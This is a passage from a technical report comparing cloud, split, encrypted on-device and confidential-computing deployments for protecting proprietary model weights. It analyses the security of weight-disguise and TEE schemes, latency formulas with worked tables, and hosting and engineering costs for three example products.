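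*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes a way to disguise convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small tables of weights, called kernels, across them. The method subtracts a mixture of random kernels from each real one, adds decoy kernels and shuffles the whole set. The record of these changes stays inside the TEE. The protected networks ran at about 71% of the speed of the comparison system, while an earlier scheme called GroupCover reached 56%.

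In the efficient version, the scheme subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer, which resembles ArrowCloak's mistake. Suppose two kernels are (3, 1) and (1, 2) and the mixture is (4, −2). The disguised kernels are (−1, 3) and (−3, 4). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −1), which is also the difference between the original kernels. The mixture cancels, so only the shuffling still protects the kernels. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attack that exploits this.

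The paper reports that copies made from the disguised weights were only 0.56 times as accurate as copies made from queries alone. An attacker could match the query-only copies by ignoring the disguised weights, so a figure below 1 shows that the attack was poor and is little evidence about the defence. The paper is also an unfinished draft. Its abstract claims a 16% reduction in overhead, followed by a note to replace the number with the real one.

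*DistilLock* uses disguised weights to let a customer train its own smaller model on a proprietary model's answers, without sending data out or seeing the original weights. This could suit the hospital, which may, under product C's statement, make a small imitation for its own use. But the design is only as secure as its disguise, and disguises have a poor record so far.

### A protected server in the hospital

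Product C runs on a server, where better hardware is available. Some recent data-centre graphics processors, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, can work as part of a TEE. The main processor protects a virtual machine from the rest of the computer, the graphics processor protects its own memory, and the two processors encrypt the data they exchange. This is usually called confidential computing.

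*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the protection on Hopper processors adds less than 7% overhead for most requests to language models, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data as it moves between the two processors. Product C's 16 GB would fit easily in the memory of a single Hopper card, so its owner would not need to split the model or disguise its weights.

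Cloud customers normally use confidential computing to keep their data from the company that runs the servers. Here the hospital runs the server, and the model's owner wants protection from the hospital. The owner's key server would check attestation reports from both processors and then release the key. The machine must connect to the key server when the model starts, but the reports contain no patient data. The hospital can then disconnect the machine, and has good reason to, because it cannot see inside the TEE to check what the owner's software does with the hospital's records.

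A hospital with only one protected graphics processor could in principle add ordinary ones and give them masked weights. *Maverick* (2026) measured such a system, MOSAIC. The masked weights took up about 290 GB and filled three H200 cards, which are among the largest Nvidia makes. The cards took 479 milliseconds per token, so the system could write only about two tokens a second. Adding ordinary cards in this way would waste money if the model already fits on the protected one.

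### When the attacker can open the machine

A TEE protects against software attacks much better than against physical ones. TrustZone does not encrypt its memory, so an attacker who tapped a phone's memory chips could read the weights. Wang and colleagues exclude such attacks and leave defending against them to future hardware. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also exclude side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from timing, power use or patterns of memory access.

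Server processors encrypt a TEE's memory, but this has not stopped academic teams from attacking Intel and AMD servers since 2025 by fitting a small device between the processor and its memory modules. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, so an observer can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets. Some teams recovered keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass for a genuine TEE, and the model owner's server will send that computer the model's decryption key.

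The danger is greatest if the key server accepts any genuine processor, because a signing key taken from a machine anywhere in the world would then unlock product C. The owner can instead register the hospital's own server and release product C's key only to that machine. A thief would then have to attack that server, which the hospital can keep in a locked room with seals on the case. These measures don't stop an administrator who has permission to open the server.

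Confidential computing therefore works much better against the intruder in product C's statement than against the administrator, because the intruder comes in over the network and cannot attach anything to the memory. An administrator with the right equipment might succeed, but would have to tamper with a machine that the hospital is responsible for under its contract.

### What developers can use today

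Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on the security of on-device models and found that half of the proposed defences addressed intellectual property theft, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. Few of these defences are available to developers of ordinary apps.

The main obstacle on phones is getting the manufacturer's permission, unless the manufacturer is protecting its own models. OP-TEE only runs programs with a valid signature, and the phone's manufacturer normally decides whose programs can run. Product B's bank could not put its face check in TrustZone just by including it in the app. It would need an agreement with each manufacturer and a version for each TEE, and it would still have to support phones that were not covered.

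Huang and colleagues list protected virtual machines alongside TrustZone as a form of isolation on phones. These virtual machines could give a model more memory than a traditional TEE, but a developer should first check whether ordinary apps can use them on its customers' phones. The choice is also limited on laptops. Mao and colleagues note that most TEEs with large protected memories are made for cloud servers, not consumer devices.

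App developers can use the phone's key store or Apple's model encryption, but neither runs the model in a TEE. This matters less for product B, because the bank has already accepted that a fraudster may learn the weights. Product A has no protected option in the browser. Product C's owner can buy suitable hardware now, provided the hospital agrees to run the model on a specific kind of server.

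## Measuring latency

Users will notice how long they wait, whichever deployment the owner chooses. One number describes this wait for a classifier, but people start reading a language model's output before it is finished, so its latency is measured by both the time to the first token and the time between later tokens.

### A formula for each deployment

A cloud-hosted model has to receive the input before it can start. If the input has size *s* and the client uploads at speed *u*, the total time is

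*T* = *s*/*u* + *R* + *Q* + *C*,

where *R* is the network round trip, *Q* the wait in the server's queue and *C* the server's computation. In a split model, the client computes first and sends a hidden state of size *h*:

*T* = *D*′ + *h*/*u* + *R* + *Q* + *C*′.

*D*′ is the client's share of the computation and *C*′ the server's. An encrypted model on the device has one formula for the first use and another for later ones:

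*T* = *m*/*d* + *K* + *L* + *D* the first time, and *T* = *D* afterwards.

Here *m* is the size of the model file, *d* the download speed, *K* the time to get the key and decrypt the weights, *L* the time to load them, and *D* the time the device takes to run the whole model.

The first two formulas assume an open connection. Opening a secure one usually takes two extra round trips. A new connection also sends only about 15 KB before waiting for the server's acknowledgment, so a 100 KB photograph needs roughly two more round trips, while a 4 KB hidden state needs none.

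The queue is the hardest term to predict, because it depends on other customers. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) models a language model server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. If requests arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, and each takes a time *S*, the average wait is

*Q* = *λ*E[*S*²] / (2(1 − *λ*E[*S*])),

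where E means the average. Suppose every request takes 20 milliseconds. At 25 requests a second the server is busy half the time, and the average wait is 10 milliseconds. At 45 a second the wait is 90 milliseconds, and at 49 it is 490. Variety makes it worse. If nine requests in ten take 10 milliseconds and the tenth takes 110, the average is still 20, but the wait at 45 requests a second rises from 90 to about 290 milliseconds. Language models have this problem because some answers are much longer than others.

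### The slowest few per cent

The median describes a typical request, but half of all requests are slower, and a few may be much slower. Someone who makes 20 requests a day has a 64% chance of encountering at least one of the slowest 5% that day. The owner should therefore also look at the 95th and 99th percentiles, the times within which 95% and 99% of requests finish.

Network delays have long tails. Ookla's *Beyond Download Speed* (2026) compared 5G networks in 22 countries when idle and under load, using 2025 data from the company's Speedtest service. The delay under load was 3.7 to 11.4 times the idle delay, depending on the country. At those ratios, a round trip that takes 50 milliseconds on an idle network would take 185 to 570 milliseconds under load.

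Latency also varies on servers. *DiSCo* (Sun, Wang and Lai, 2025) measured it for four commercial language model services. The first token from one small OpenAI model usually arrived in about 0.3 seconds but took several seconds at busy times. Response times were much steadier for models running on the researchers' own graphics processors.

### How long is a round trip?

A network delay of about 50 milliseconds is a reasonable assumption for a phone. Ookla found typical 5G delays below that in 18 of its 22 countries. The US figure was slightly higher, at 50.5 milliseconds, according to Telecompetitor's *Is 5G Ready for AI?* For US home internet over mobile networks, IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2025) gives medians of 50 to 67 milliseconds, depending on the carrier.

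These tests often use a nearby server, but the model owner's server may be further away. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* gives a latency of 66 to 77 milliseconds for US 5G connections to cloud servers. Ookla also found that the choice of cloud provider within one country could change latency by nearly 100 milliseconds.

Reported latency also depends on the measurement method. ISPreview's *Ofcom Study Examines UK Speed and Coverage* (2025) reports averages of 15 to 21 milliseconds for UK operators on 5G. ISPreview's *Opensignal Q1 2026 Study Ranks UK Bottom for 5G Mobile Performance* (2026) reports 39.5 milliseconds for ordinary 5G across Europe. Both use data from Opensignal's app, but the two studies probably timed different things, because the second ranks the UK last for download speed and British networks are unlikely to respond twice as fast as those elsewhere in Europe. Published figures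 can give an owner a rough idea of latency, but the owner still needs to measure the path to its own server.

### Product A: a photograph or a hidden state

Product A's owner can either upload each visitor's photograph, which is about 100 KB, or put most of the classifier on the device and upload a 4 KB hidden state. ISPreview reports global medians for standalone 5G, the newer kind, of 16.91 megabits a second for uploads and 42 milliseconds for latency. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has a less demanding standard for good mobile service of 1.5 megabits a second and 50 milliseconds.

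| | Photograph to the cloud | Hidden state to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Upload at the 5G median | 47 ms | 2 ms |
| Upload plus round trip | 89 ms | 44 ms |
| Upload at Ofcom's minimum | 533 ms | 22 ms |
| Upload plus round trip | 583 ms | 72 ms |

The split processes each photograph faster, but the browser first has to download 46 MB of weights. At 142 megabits a second, the UK median for standalone 5G, this takes 2.6 seconds. The split saves 45 milliseconds per photograph, so a visitor would have to submit 58 photographs before it saved any time. At Ofcom's minimum download speed of 5 megabits a second, the download takes 74 seconds and the visitor would have to submit 144 photographs, whereas most visitors submit a few.

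The owner can also make the cloud version faster. Many image classifiers shrink every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. If the browser does this before uploading, the file may be only 20 KB, and the split's advantage at the 5G median falls to about 8 milliseconds. For the split to be faster, the visitor's device would have to run nearly the whole classifier no more than about 8 milliseconds slower than the server. Few phones could do that, so cloud hosting is both faster and safer for product A.

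### Product B: the first start and later checks

Product B's face check should run quickly once it is ready. *LensLapse* (2026) timed small language models in a browser on an Apple M1 Max computer. After a warm-up, a model with 14 million weights handled a short prompt in 63 milliseconds on the graphics processor and 66 on the main processor. The paper also imitated a cheap laptop by slowing the main processor to a quarter of its speed. This raised the time for a 70-million-weight model from 70 to 233 milliseconds, even when the graphics processor did most of the computation.

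*GenomeOcean Anywhere* (2026) reports that a genome model running in Chrome reached only 71 to 76% of the speed of the same software outside the browser. A face check uses a different kind of model, and an app avoids some of the browser's overhead, so 50 milliseconds per check is plausible for product B on a good phone.

The first check takes much longer. Downloading the 10 MB model takes 0.56 seconds at 142 megabits a second, requesting the key takes at least 0.04, and decryption takes about 0.2. If loading takes 0.3 seconds and the check itself takes 0.05, the customer waits about 1.15 seconds. The next day the encrypted file is already on the phone, and if the key is too, the first check takes 0.55 seconds. If the app stays open, a second check takes 0.05 seconds.

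A cloud-hosted check of a 100 KB photograph would take about 0.1 seconds on the same network. A customer who opens the app once a day for one check would therefore get a faster answer from the cloud, even though the phone takes less time to run the model than the network takes to send the photograph. The bank can hide the difference by decrypting and loading the model while the customer types a username or lines up the camera.

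The bank should also plan for repeated first starts. Google's web.dev guide *The client-side AI stack* warns that a browser or operating system can remove a stored model at any time. An app can avoid this by including the encrypted model in its package, which also means the customer downloads the model when installing the app.

### Product C: one trip for every token

A language model chooses each token using all the tokens before it. If product C ran on the hospital's machine with its last layer on the owner's server, the machine could not start on the second token until the server had returned the first. An answer of 500 tokens would need 500 round trips, which at 50 milliseconds each would add 25 seconds of waiting. More bandwidth would barely help, because the machine would send only about 8 KB per token, or 4 MB in total, and nearly all of the delay comes from distance and routing. With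 SLIP's 70 exchanges per token, the network delay for the same answer would be 29 minutes.

A cloud-hosted model also produces one token at a time, but the loop runs entirely on the server. The client sends the prompt, waits one round trip for the first token and then receives a steady stream, so the 50-millisecond delay occurs only once.

Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured the latency of a split model over the public internet. The first two and last two layers of Mistral-7B ran on a local machine and the other 28 on a rented server. This split was meant to hide the user's text from the server, not the weights from the user, but both uses require a round trip for each token. One token took 120.2 milliseconds: 77.4 for the network, 26.2 for the local graphics processor, 15.9 for the server's and about 1 for packing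 the data. Everything except the network took 42.9 milliseconds, so with a round trip of *R* milliseconds, each token takes *R* + 42.9. This gives the following times for 500 tokens.

| Round trip | Tokens per second | Time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none (whole model on the local machine) | 39 | 13 s |
| 20 ms | 15.9 | 31 s |
| 50 ms | 10.8 | 46 s |
| 80 ms | 8.1 | 62 s |
| 150 ms | 5.2 | 96 s |

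Most adults under 45 read four or five tokens a second, according to Sun, Wang and Lai, so even the slowest speed in the table is fast enough for someone reading every word. But a doctor who wants to skim a summary, or a program that needs the complete answer, has to wait until the full text has been generated.

The table uses typical round-trip times, but the total time depends on the average. If one trip in 20 takes 500 milliseconds instead of 50, the median is still 50, but the 500 trips take 36 seconds instead of 25. Routing can add even more delay. Cunningham rented similar graphics processors in Texas from two companies. One sent all traffic through Virginia, which raised the round trip to between 200 and 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens a second.

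Reading the prompt causes a different delay. All of its tokens are known in advance, so their hidden states can be sent together in one trip. A split that withholds only the last layer needs just the last token's hidden state, but one that withholds a decoder layer has to exchange a hidden state for every token of the prompt. Ookla cites an average prompt length of more than 6,000 tokens in late 2025. At 8 KB per hidden state, a prompt of that length produces about 49 MB of data, which takes 23 seconds to upload at the median 5G upload speed.

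The hospital has ruled out sending data to the owner, so product C would keep its withheld part in a TEE on the same machine or, at most, in a sealed server in the same building. At half a millisecond per round trip, 500 trips add a quarter of a second. Running the whole model on a protected graphics processor avoids these trips, and the main wait is then about half a minute of decryption at start-up.

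### Sending several tokens per trip

Batching, or processing several inputs together, helps when the inputs are independent. If a visitor gives a split version of product A 20 photographs at once, the client can send all 20 hidden states in one message, which takes about 80 milliseconds including the round trip. A server can also batch requests from different customers, which lets it serve more customers but doesn't speed up any one answer. Each token of an answer depends on the earlier ones, so a client can only batch tokens by guessing the earlier ones.

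In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and adds one token of its own. Suppose each guess has a probability *α* of being accepted if the ones before it were, and the draft model guesses *γ* tokens. The expected number of tokens per trip is then

1 + *α* + *α*² + … + *α*^*γ* = (1 − *α*^(*γ*+1)) / (1 − *α*).

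With five guesses and *α* = 0.7, each trip produces an average of 2.94 tokens, so 500 tokens need about 170 trips. If each guess takes 10 milliseconds, checking takes no longer than producing one token, and the network round trip is 50 milliseconds, each trip in Cunningham's set-up would take 143 milliseconds. The answer would take 24 seconds instead of 46, which is still nearly twice as long as running the whole model locally.

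Cunningham tried a method that takes less computation, reusing short word sequences from the model's earlier guesses instead of running a draft model. On average, it gained only 1.2 to 1.25 tokens per trip and raised the speed from 8.3 to at most 9.3 tokens a second, though computer code, which is repetitive, reached 10.5. Creative writing was slightly slower than with no guessing, because checking the wrong guesses took more time than the right ones saved.

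Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati (2026), in *Speculation at a Distance*, doubt that drafting across a network is worthwhile if the server holds the complete large model. With the same two models and the same computing times, drafting on the server avoids the round trip. In the example above, with a server that takes 50 milliseconds per pass, drafting on the server gives a token every 34 milliseconds, while drafting on the client gives one every 51, slightly slower than the 50 milliseconds the server needs without any drafting. With a server that takes only 20 milliseconds per pass, the client's drafts would have to be right at least about 85% of the time, and the round trip would have to stay below 13 milliseconds. Drafting on clients does let the server handle more of them, so it may still save the owner money.

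A client can also send new drafts before the last reply arrives. *SpecRelay* (2026) sends several drafts ahead and drops those that a reply proves wrong, which made generation up to 50% faster than waiting for each reply. With 250 milliseconds of added delay, its complete system was 1.55 to 1.95 times as fast as the older method, partly because a smaller model on the device answered more than half of the questions without using the network. The comparison was with another system that drafts on the client, so it doesn't resolve the objection by Lyu and colleagues.

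This trick works less well for a split model. *SpecRelay* sends only token numbers, about 3 KB for a set of roughly 100 guesses. A split model of product C's shape would have to send a hidden state for each guess. The whole set would be about 800 KB, which takes 390 milliseconds to upload at the 5G median, so the owner would have to send far fewer guesses at a time.

### When the server is faster anyway

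Running a model on a slow client can add more computing time than it saves in network time. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, ran a language model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, on two expensive phones. An iPhone 16 Pro started at 40 tokens a second and slowed to 24 as it heated up. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at about 10.

Speeds vary even more in browsers. In *Llamas on the Web*, Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 16 graphics processors. The weakest devices, which included some phones, could fit only the four smallest models and generated 4 to 17 tokens a second, while the strongest reached 30 to 100. On the same Apple computer, one model ran at about 52 tokens a second in Chrome and about 1 in Firefox.

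The server's speed advantage is greatest for long prompts. On a device, the time to the first token grows roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt, while Sun, Wang and Lai found almost no such relationship for commercial services. One of their test phones, a Pixel 7 Pro running a model with 1.1 billion weights, processed 31 prompt tokens a second. At that rate, the first word of a reply to a 500-token prompt would take 16 seconds, longer than the several seconds a busy server might take. In *P/D-Device* (2025), the cloud processes the long prompt and sends the device a shorter one. This cut the average wait for the first token by 60%, but the answers scored about 85% as well as the cloud's own.

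A reply in the forum thread *What are the limits of client side loading with tfjs?* suggests running the model locally on fast devices and using a server for slow ones. This gives most users a quick answer. It is a poor compromise for a secret model, because the owner has to pay for servers and still exposes the weights to everyone with a fast device.

### Running the measurement

The owner should start by listing the devices and networks its customers use, including old phones. The client's clock should start when the user submits the input and stop when the answer is usable. Recording each term of the formula separately shows which one to improve. A timer inside the graphics processor can miss most of the delay. In *GenomeOcean Anywhere*, the processor worked for 0.04 to 0.06 milliseconds on one step, but the browser took 2.3 milliseconds to complete it. *Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch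 Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors* (2026) found the opposite error in simple benchmarks, which overstated the time needed to hand an operation to the graphics processor by a factor of about 20.

First-run latency should be reported in a separate column. Tummalapalli and colleagues let each device rest for ten minutes, loaded the model, discarded one run and then timed 20 more. Their laptop was slowest on its first run, at 94 tokens a second compared with 132 later, while the iPhone was fastest at the start, so a single run could have misled them in either direction. Levine and colleagues found that the first run in a browser can also include 1 to 5 seconds of preparing code for the graphics processor. Twenty runs are enough to see a phone heat up but too few to measure the slowest 1% of requests. A thousand requests, spread over busy and quiet hours, would include about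 ten of those.

The formulas are useful for checking other people's results. Cunningham reports 13 to 17 tokens a second for one version of the split system at a round trip of about 80 milliseconds. At 122.9 milliseconds per trip, that speed would require 1.6 to 2.1 tokens per trip, but the paper's controlled tests averaged about 1.2. The faster figures came from interactive sessions, and the controlled result of 8 to 9 tokens a second is a safer basis for planning.

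Testing with short answers can hide the delay that splitting a model adds. If a model takes one second to read a prompt and the test asks for a single token, a 50-millisecond round trip adds only 5%. A vendor could truthfully report this figure for a design that adds 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. Testing with the client and server in the same room hides the delay for answers of any length.

A load test can also miss the worst delays if it waits for each reply before sending the next request. Suppose a server answers in 50 milliseconds for 90 seconds and then freezes for 10 seconds. The test records 1,800 fast answers and one slow one, and reports that 99.9% of requests took 50 milliseconds. Real customers don't wait for each other. If 20 arrive every second, 200 of the 2,000, or 10%, arrive during the freeze and have to wait for it to end.

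## Counting infrastructure cost and engineering effort

Part of a deployment's cost is the monthly bill from a cloud or content delivery company. The rest is engineers' time, which is harder to estimate and often costs more.

### A cost formula for each deployment

The monthly cost of a cloud-hosted model is

*N* × *t* × *p* / *u* + *S*,

where *N* is the number of requests, *t* the computing time for each, and *p* the price of a machine per second. The utilisation, *u*, is the share of the paid time that the machine spends computing. *S* is the cost of spare capacity, meaning machines that the owner keeps running in case others fail or demand jumps.

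A split model has the same kinds of cost for its withheld part, plus the cost of delivering the shipped part:

*N* × *t*′ × *p*′ / *u*′ + *S*′ + *V* × *s*′ × *d*.

*V* is the number of downloads in the month, *s*′ is the size of the shipped part, and *d* is the delivery price per gigabyte. *S*′ includes servers that must always be ready to accept a connection, even if they have almost nothing to compute.

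For an encrypted model on the device, the cost is

*V* × *s* × *d* + *K*,

where *s* is the size of the whole model and *K* the cost of the key service. The number of requests doesn't appear, because the customer's device does the computing.

### Product A with a million users

Suppose a million people each submit ten photographs a day to product A, or 300 million a month. If each photograph takes 0.01 seconds on an L4, one of Nvidia's smaller data-centre graphics processors, the month's photographs take 3 million seconds. Google Cloud's *Cloud Run pricing* lists the L4 at $0.0001867 per second. Adding four processor cores and 16 GiB of memory brings the total price to $0.00029 per second, or $1.05 an hour.

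The average load is 116 photographs a second, which would keep 1.2 machines busy. Traffic might be three times the average in the evening and almost stop at night, so 30% utilisation is a reasonable guess. The owner then pays $2,907 for 10 million seconds of machine time a month. A spare machine adds $753 a month because Google Cloud charges the full rate for reserved graphics processors even when they are idle, according to its *GPU support for services*. The total is about $3,660 a month, or 0.37 cents per user.

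If the owner withholds only the last layer, the server does about 2 million multiplications per photograph. An ordinary processor core should do these in roughly a millisecond. Two small machines, one of them a spare, cost $98 a month. An encrypted version needs a similar pair to issue keys, so *K* is also about $98.

Each release to a million users requires 50 TB of data transfer for the complete model, or 46 TB for the split version. Prices for this vary widely. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudFront Flat-Rate Pricing Plans* gives a starting rate of $0.09 per gigabyte for data leaving Amazon's cloud, AWS. AWS also sells a $15 monthly plan that includes up to 50 TB and has no overage charges (AWS, 2025). Cloudflare, a rival delivery company, charges nothing for the transfer and $0.36 per million reads.

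| Delivery service | Cost of one 50 TB release |
|---|---|
| AWS, at its starting rate | $4,500 |
| AWS, $15 plan | $15 |
| Cloudflare | about $0.36, plus a negligible charge for storage |

The $15 plan would leave no allowance for the rest of the website. Even so, comparing delivery prices can save the owner far more money than spending weeks shrinking the model.

All the prices here are published, but the computing time and utilisation are estimates based on judgement, which the owner should replace with measurements. For example, if batching cut the computing time to 0.002 seconds, the computing would cost $581 and the spare machine would be the largest cost.

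With cheap delivery, the split version saves about $42,600 a year compared with cloud hosting. That would pay one engineer for three and a half months at the $145,000 salary Sun and colleagues assumed.

### How many requests justify a download?

Leaving aside the spare machine and the key service, shipping the model is cheaper once a user makes more than

*n* = *s* × *d* × *u* / (*t* × *p*)

requests per download. With product A's numbers, this gives the following results.

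| Utilisation of the cloud machines | Break-even at $0.09 per GB | Time to reach it at ten requests a day | Break-even with the $15 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 155 requests | 15 days | 0.5 requests |
| 30% | 464 requests | 46 days | 1.5 requests |
| 60% | 929 requests | 93 days | 3.1 requests |

At the high delivery price, whether shipping the model is cheaper than cloud hosting depends on how often the owner releases a new version. If every user downloads every release, weekly releases cost about $19,500 a month, monthly ones $4,500 and quarterly ones $1,500. Cloud hosting costs $3,660 a month however often the model changes. At the low delivery prices, shipping is cheaper for almost anyone who uses the model more than once or twice. Weekly releases would exceed the $15 plan's allowance, but they would still cost less than $2 a month at Cloudflare's prices.

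Low utilisation is a particular problem for small products. With 10,000 users, product A needs only about eight hours of computing a month, but one machine that is always on still costs $753, or 7.5 cents per user. That is about 20 times the cost per user with a million users. The owner could shut the machine down when it is idle, but the next visitor would then have to wait for it to start. Delivering the model to 10,000 users transfers 500 GB, which fits within the free terabyte a month in AWS's *Amazon CloudFront pay-as-you-go pricing*.

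Cloud companies' examples of high utilisation can mislead model owners. Google Cloud prices a service with 10 million requests a month, each lasting 0.4 seconds, at $86.49 if a machine handles one request at a time and $18.91 if it handles up to 20 at once. The lower price is realistic for a web service that spends most of those 0.4 seconds waiting for a database. A neural network keeps the processor busy throughout, so 20 requests sharing one core would each take much longer.

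### What app stores charge for delivery

Product B's bank would pay nothing extra for delivery. According to Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, the Android app store hosts, delivers and updates developers' models "at no additional cost". Apple includes up to 200 GB of hosting per app in its paid developer programme. The bank could also put the encrypted 10 MB model in the main part of its Android app, where Google allows up to 200 MB.

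Google's app store allows 1.5 GB for each package of models and 4 GB for the whole app. If a download exceeds 200 MB and the phone is not on Wi-Fi, the user has to agree before it starts. Product C's 16 GB would exceed these size limits, but they don't apply because it is installed on a hospital server without an app store.

Encrypting a model can also make app updates larger. Google Play updates an app by sending only the parts of its files that changed. But each new version of a model needs fresh encryption, which changes nearly the whole encrypted file, even if the owner retrained only one layer. The owner can avoid this by encrypting each layer separately and re-encrypting only the layers that changed.

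Shipping a model in a phone app is very cheap because delivery is free, but a face check is also cheap to host. If a million customers each use it once a day, and a check takes as much computing as one of product A's photographs, hosting costs about $1,040 a month, including $753 for the spare machine. A bank of this size should not choose between shipping and hosting on the basis of these costs.

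### Product C: renting or buying the hardware

Product C needs an expensive graphics processor wherever it runs. If the owner hosted it, the cost would depend heavily on when and how the owner rented the machine. Nebius, a cloud company, charged $2.95 an hour for Nvidia's H100 in May 2026. The price was $3.85 by September and rose to $4.50 in October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese report. That is a 53% rise in about five months.

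Many customers pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. Long contracts have also been cheaper, though SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price under one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It also reports that capacity without a contract had sold out. The cost formula leaves out the risk that an owner may be unable to rent another machine at any reasonable price when demand jumps.

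Renting one H100 all year costs $39,420 at Nebius's October price and $20,586 at the March contract price. Suppose the hospital instead buys a $50,000 server with one protected H100, and it lasts four years. If the server draws one kilowatt at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and maintenance costs 10% of the purchase price a year, the total is about $18,800 a year. The server assumptions are guesses, and a buyer should replace them with quotations.

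The comparison so far, in which the hospital's server looks cheaper, assumes that a rented machine serves only one hospital. Hospitals are busiest at similar hours, which limits sharing, but if four could share an H100, each would cost the owner $9,855 a year at Nebius's price. The owner could also use a less expensive processor, since a model on its own servers doesn't need confidential computing. An L4 machine costs about $9,200 a year at Google's price, and its 24 GB of graphics memory would be just enough to hold the model, though responses would be slower.

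Keeping the data in the building might therefore cost the hospital about $9,000 a year more than a shared service. If doctors depend on the model and need a spare server, the difference is much larger. The model's owner pays almost nothing for infrastructure. Sending 16 GB to the hospital costs at most $1.44 per release, and the key server only has to respond when the hospital starts the model.

### The work in each deployment

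The estimates of initial work in this table are judgements for a small team that already has a trained model. They assume the encrypted version runs in ordinary memory, since a TEE would add much more work.

| | Cloud-hosted | Split model | Encrypted on-device |
|---|---|---|---|
| To build | API, accounts, query limits, logs, load tests | the same for a smaller server, choosing and attacking the cut, exporting two halves | encryption, key service, conversion for each platform, fallbacks |
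| For each new version | test and replace the model | test the cut again, export both halves, keep old withheld parts running | convert, encrypt, test on many devices, deliver |
| All the time | watch load and suspicious queries | the same, and match client versions | keep issuing keys, follow changes to phones and stores |
| Initial work | 1 to 2 person-months | 3 to 6 person-months | 3 to 6 person-months |

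Cloud hosting takes the least work because the owner controls the only machines that run the model. Google's service starts and stops machines automatically as traffic changes. If a new version performs badly, the owner can restore the old one for all users within minutes.

The two parts of a split model must come from the same version. Suppose product A's owner retrains the classifier and puts the new last layer on the server while some browsers still have the old shipped layers. Those browsers send hidden states of 2,048 numbers, which is the size the new last layer takes, so the server reports no error but returns wrong answers. Each request therefore needs a version number, and the server has to keep every last layer that a client might still use. Storing them costs almost nothing at about 4 MB each, but remembering to test them all is harder.

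The halves also run on different hardware. The owner has to convert the shipped half to a format that browsers can run, and check that differences in rounding between devices don't change the answers. If retraining makes the shipped half more useful to a thief, the owner may also have to move the cut, then export and test both halves again.

This makes product A's saving of $42,600 a year less attractive. At about $12,000 a month for an engineer, two to four extra months of initial work would cost $24,000 to $48,000, which is more than half of the first year's saving and possibly all of it. Two extra weeks of work on each quarterly release would use up more than half of the saving in every later year. A product with ten times as many users would save much more for the same work.

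Encrypted deployment involves the widest range of devices. Google lets developers group phones by memory, chip or device model and send each group a different machine learning model. A phone outside these groups can receive an empty package, so the app needs a fallback, such as a smaller model or a cloud service. The library that downloads models after installation can report ten states, including waiting for Wi-Fi and waiting for the user's permission, and the app has to handle each one. Google ties model updates to app updates, while Apple lets developers upload a new model separately.

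Developers have to redo some of this work when the platforms change. Apple's newer hosting requires iOS 26, and *On-demand resources size limits* warns that Apple will remove its older delivery system. Crosley's *On Demand Resources Is Deprecated* explains that an app supporting earlier versions of iOS has to host its own files and define its own format for listing them. The older system could delete unused files automatically, but with the newer one the app must delete them itself. On Android, Google will enforce new limits on each app's memory from February 2027, according to Android Authority's *Google's upcoming app memory limits could help budget phones run smoothly* (2026). Product B's model is probably too small for these limits to matter, but an app with a large language model may have to change.

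Free delivery can still fail. A developer in Apple's *Background Assets* forum described a large model whose download stayed at 0% indefinitely, although the app could read its size. One report doesn't show how common the problem is, but an app that cannot work without its model needs a plan for failed downloads.

### Rebuilding published defences

The best evidence of how much work stronger protection takes comes from Nayan and colleagues, who tried to reproduce published defences. They looked for each project's code in the paper and online, and asked the researchers for it if the paper was new. If the code had errors, poor instructions or outdated libraries, two graduate students in cybersecurity had up to a week to make it produce the published results. Projects that needed hardware or systems that were no longer available automatically counted as failures.

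| What the defence tries to prevent | Defences | Code available | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the model file in an app | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reading the device's memory or internal signals | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Imitating the model through queries | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Industry developers maintain six of the seven defences in the first row, which may explain why all of them still worked. These defences mostly encrypt the model file or convert it to another form. Defences that try to protect a running model were much harder to rebuild, usually because their code was not available. An owner who wants more than file encryption therefore has to do much more of the work alone.

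With more than a week, a company's engineers might succeed where two students failed. But reproducing a paper's results is easier than protecting a product. ShadowNet, which runs some layers in disguised form on the graphics processor and others in a TEE, counted as a success because the team reproduced its results with the three image networks from the original paper, but they could not test it on the models they had collected from real apps.

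Setting up ShadowNet took five manual steps:

1. Prepare the model with Keras, a programming library for neural networks.
2. Choose how to disguise it.
3. Split it according to a set of rules.
4. Generate the weights for the part inside the TEE.
5. Write two programs, one for the ordinary side of the device and one for the TEE.

An owner might have to repeat most of these steps for each new architecture. The TEE version supported only one model format, so models in other formats would need to be converted, which can reduce their accuracy. ShadowNet reports tests on only one development board, and it might not work on other hardware. In the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, this defence protected the model no better than leaving it exposed.

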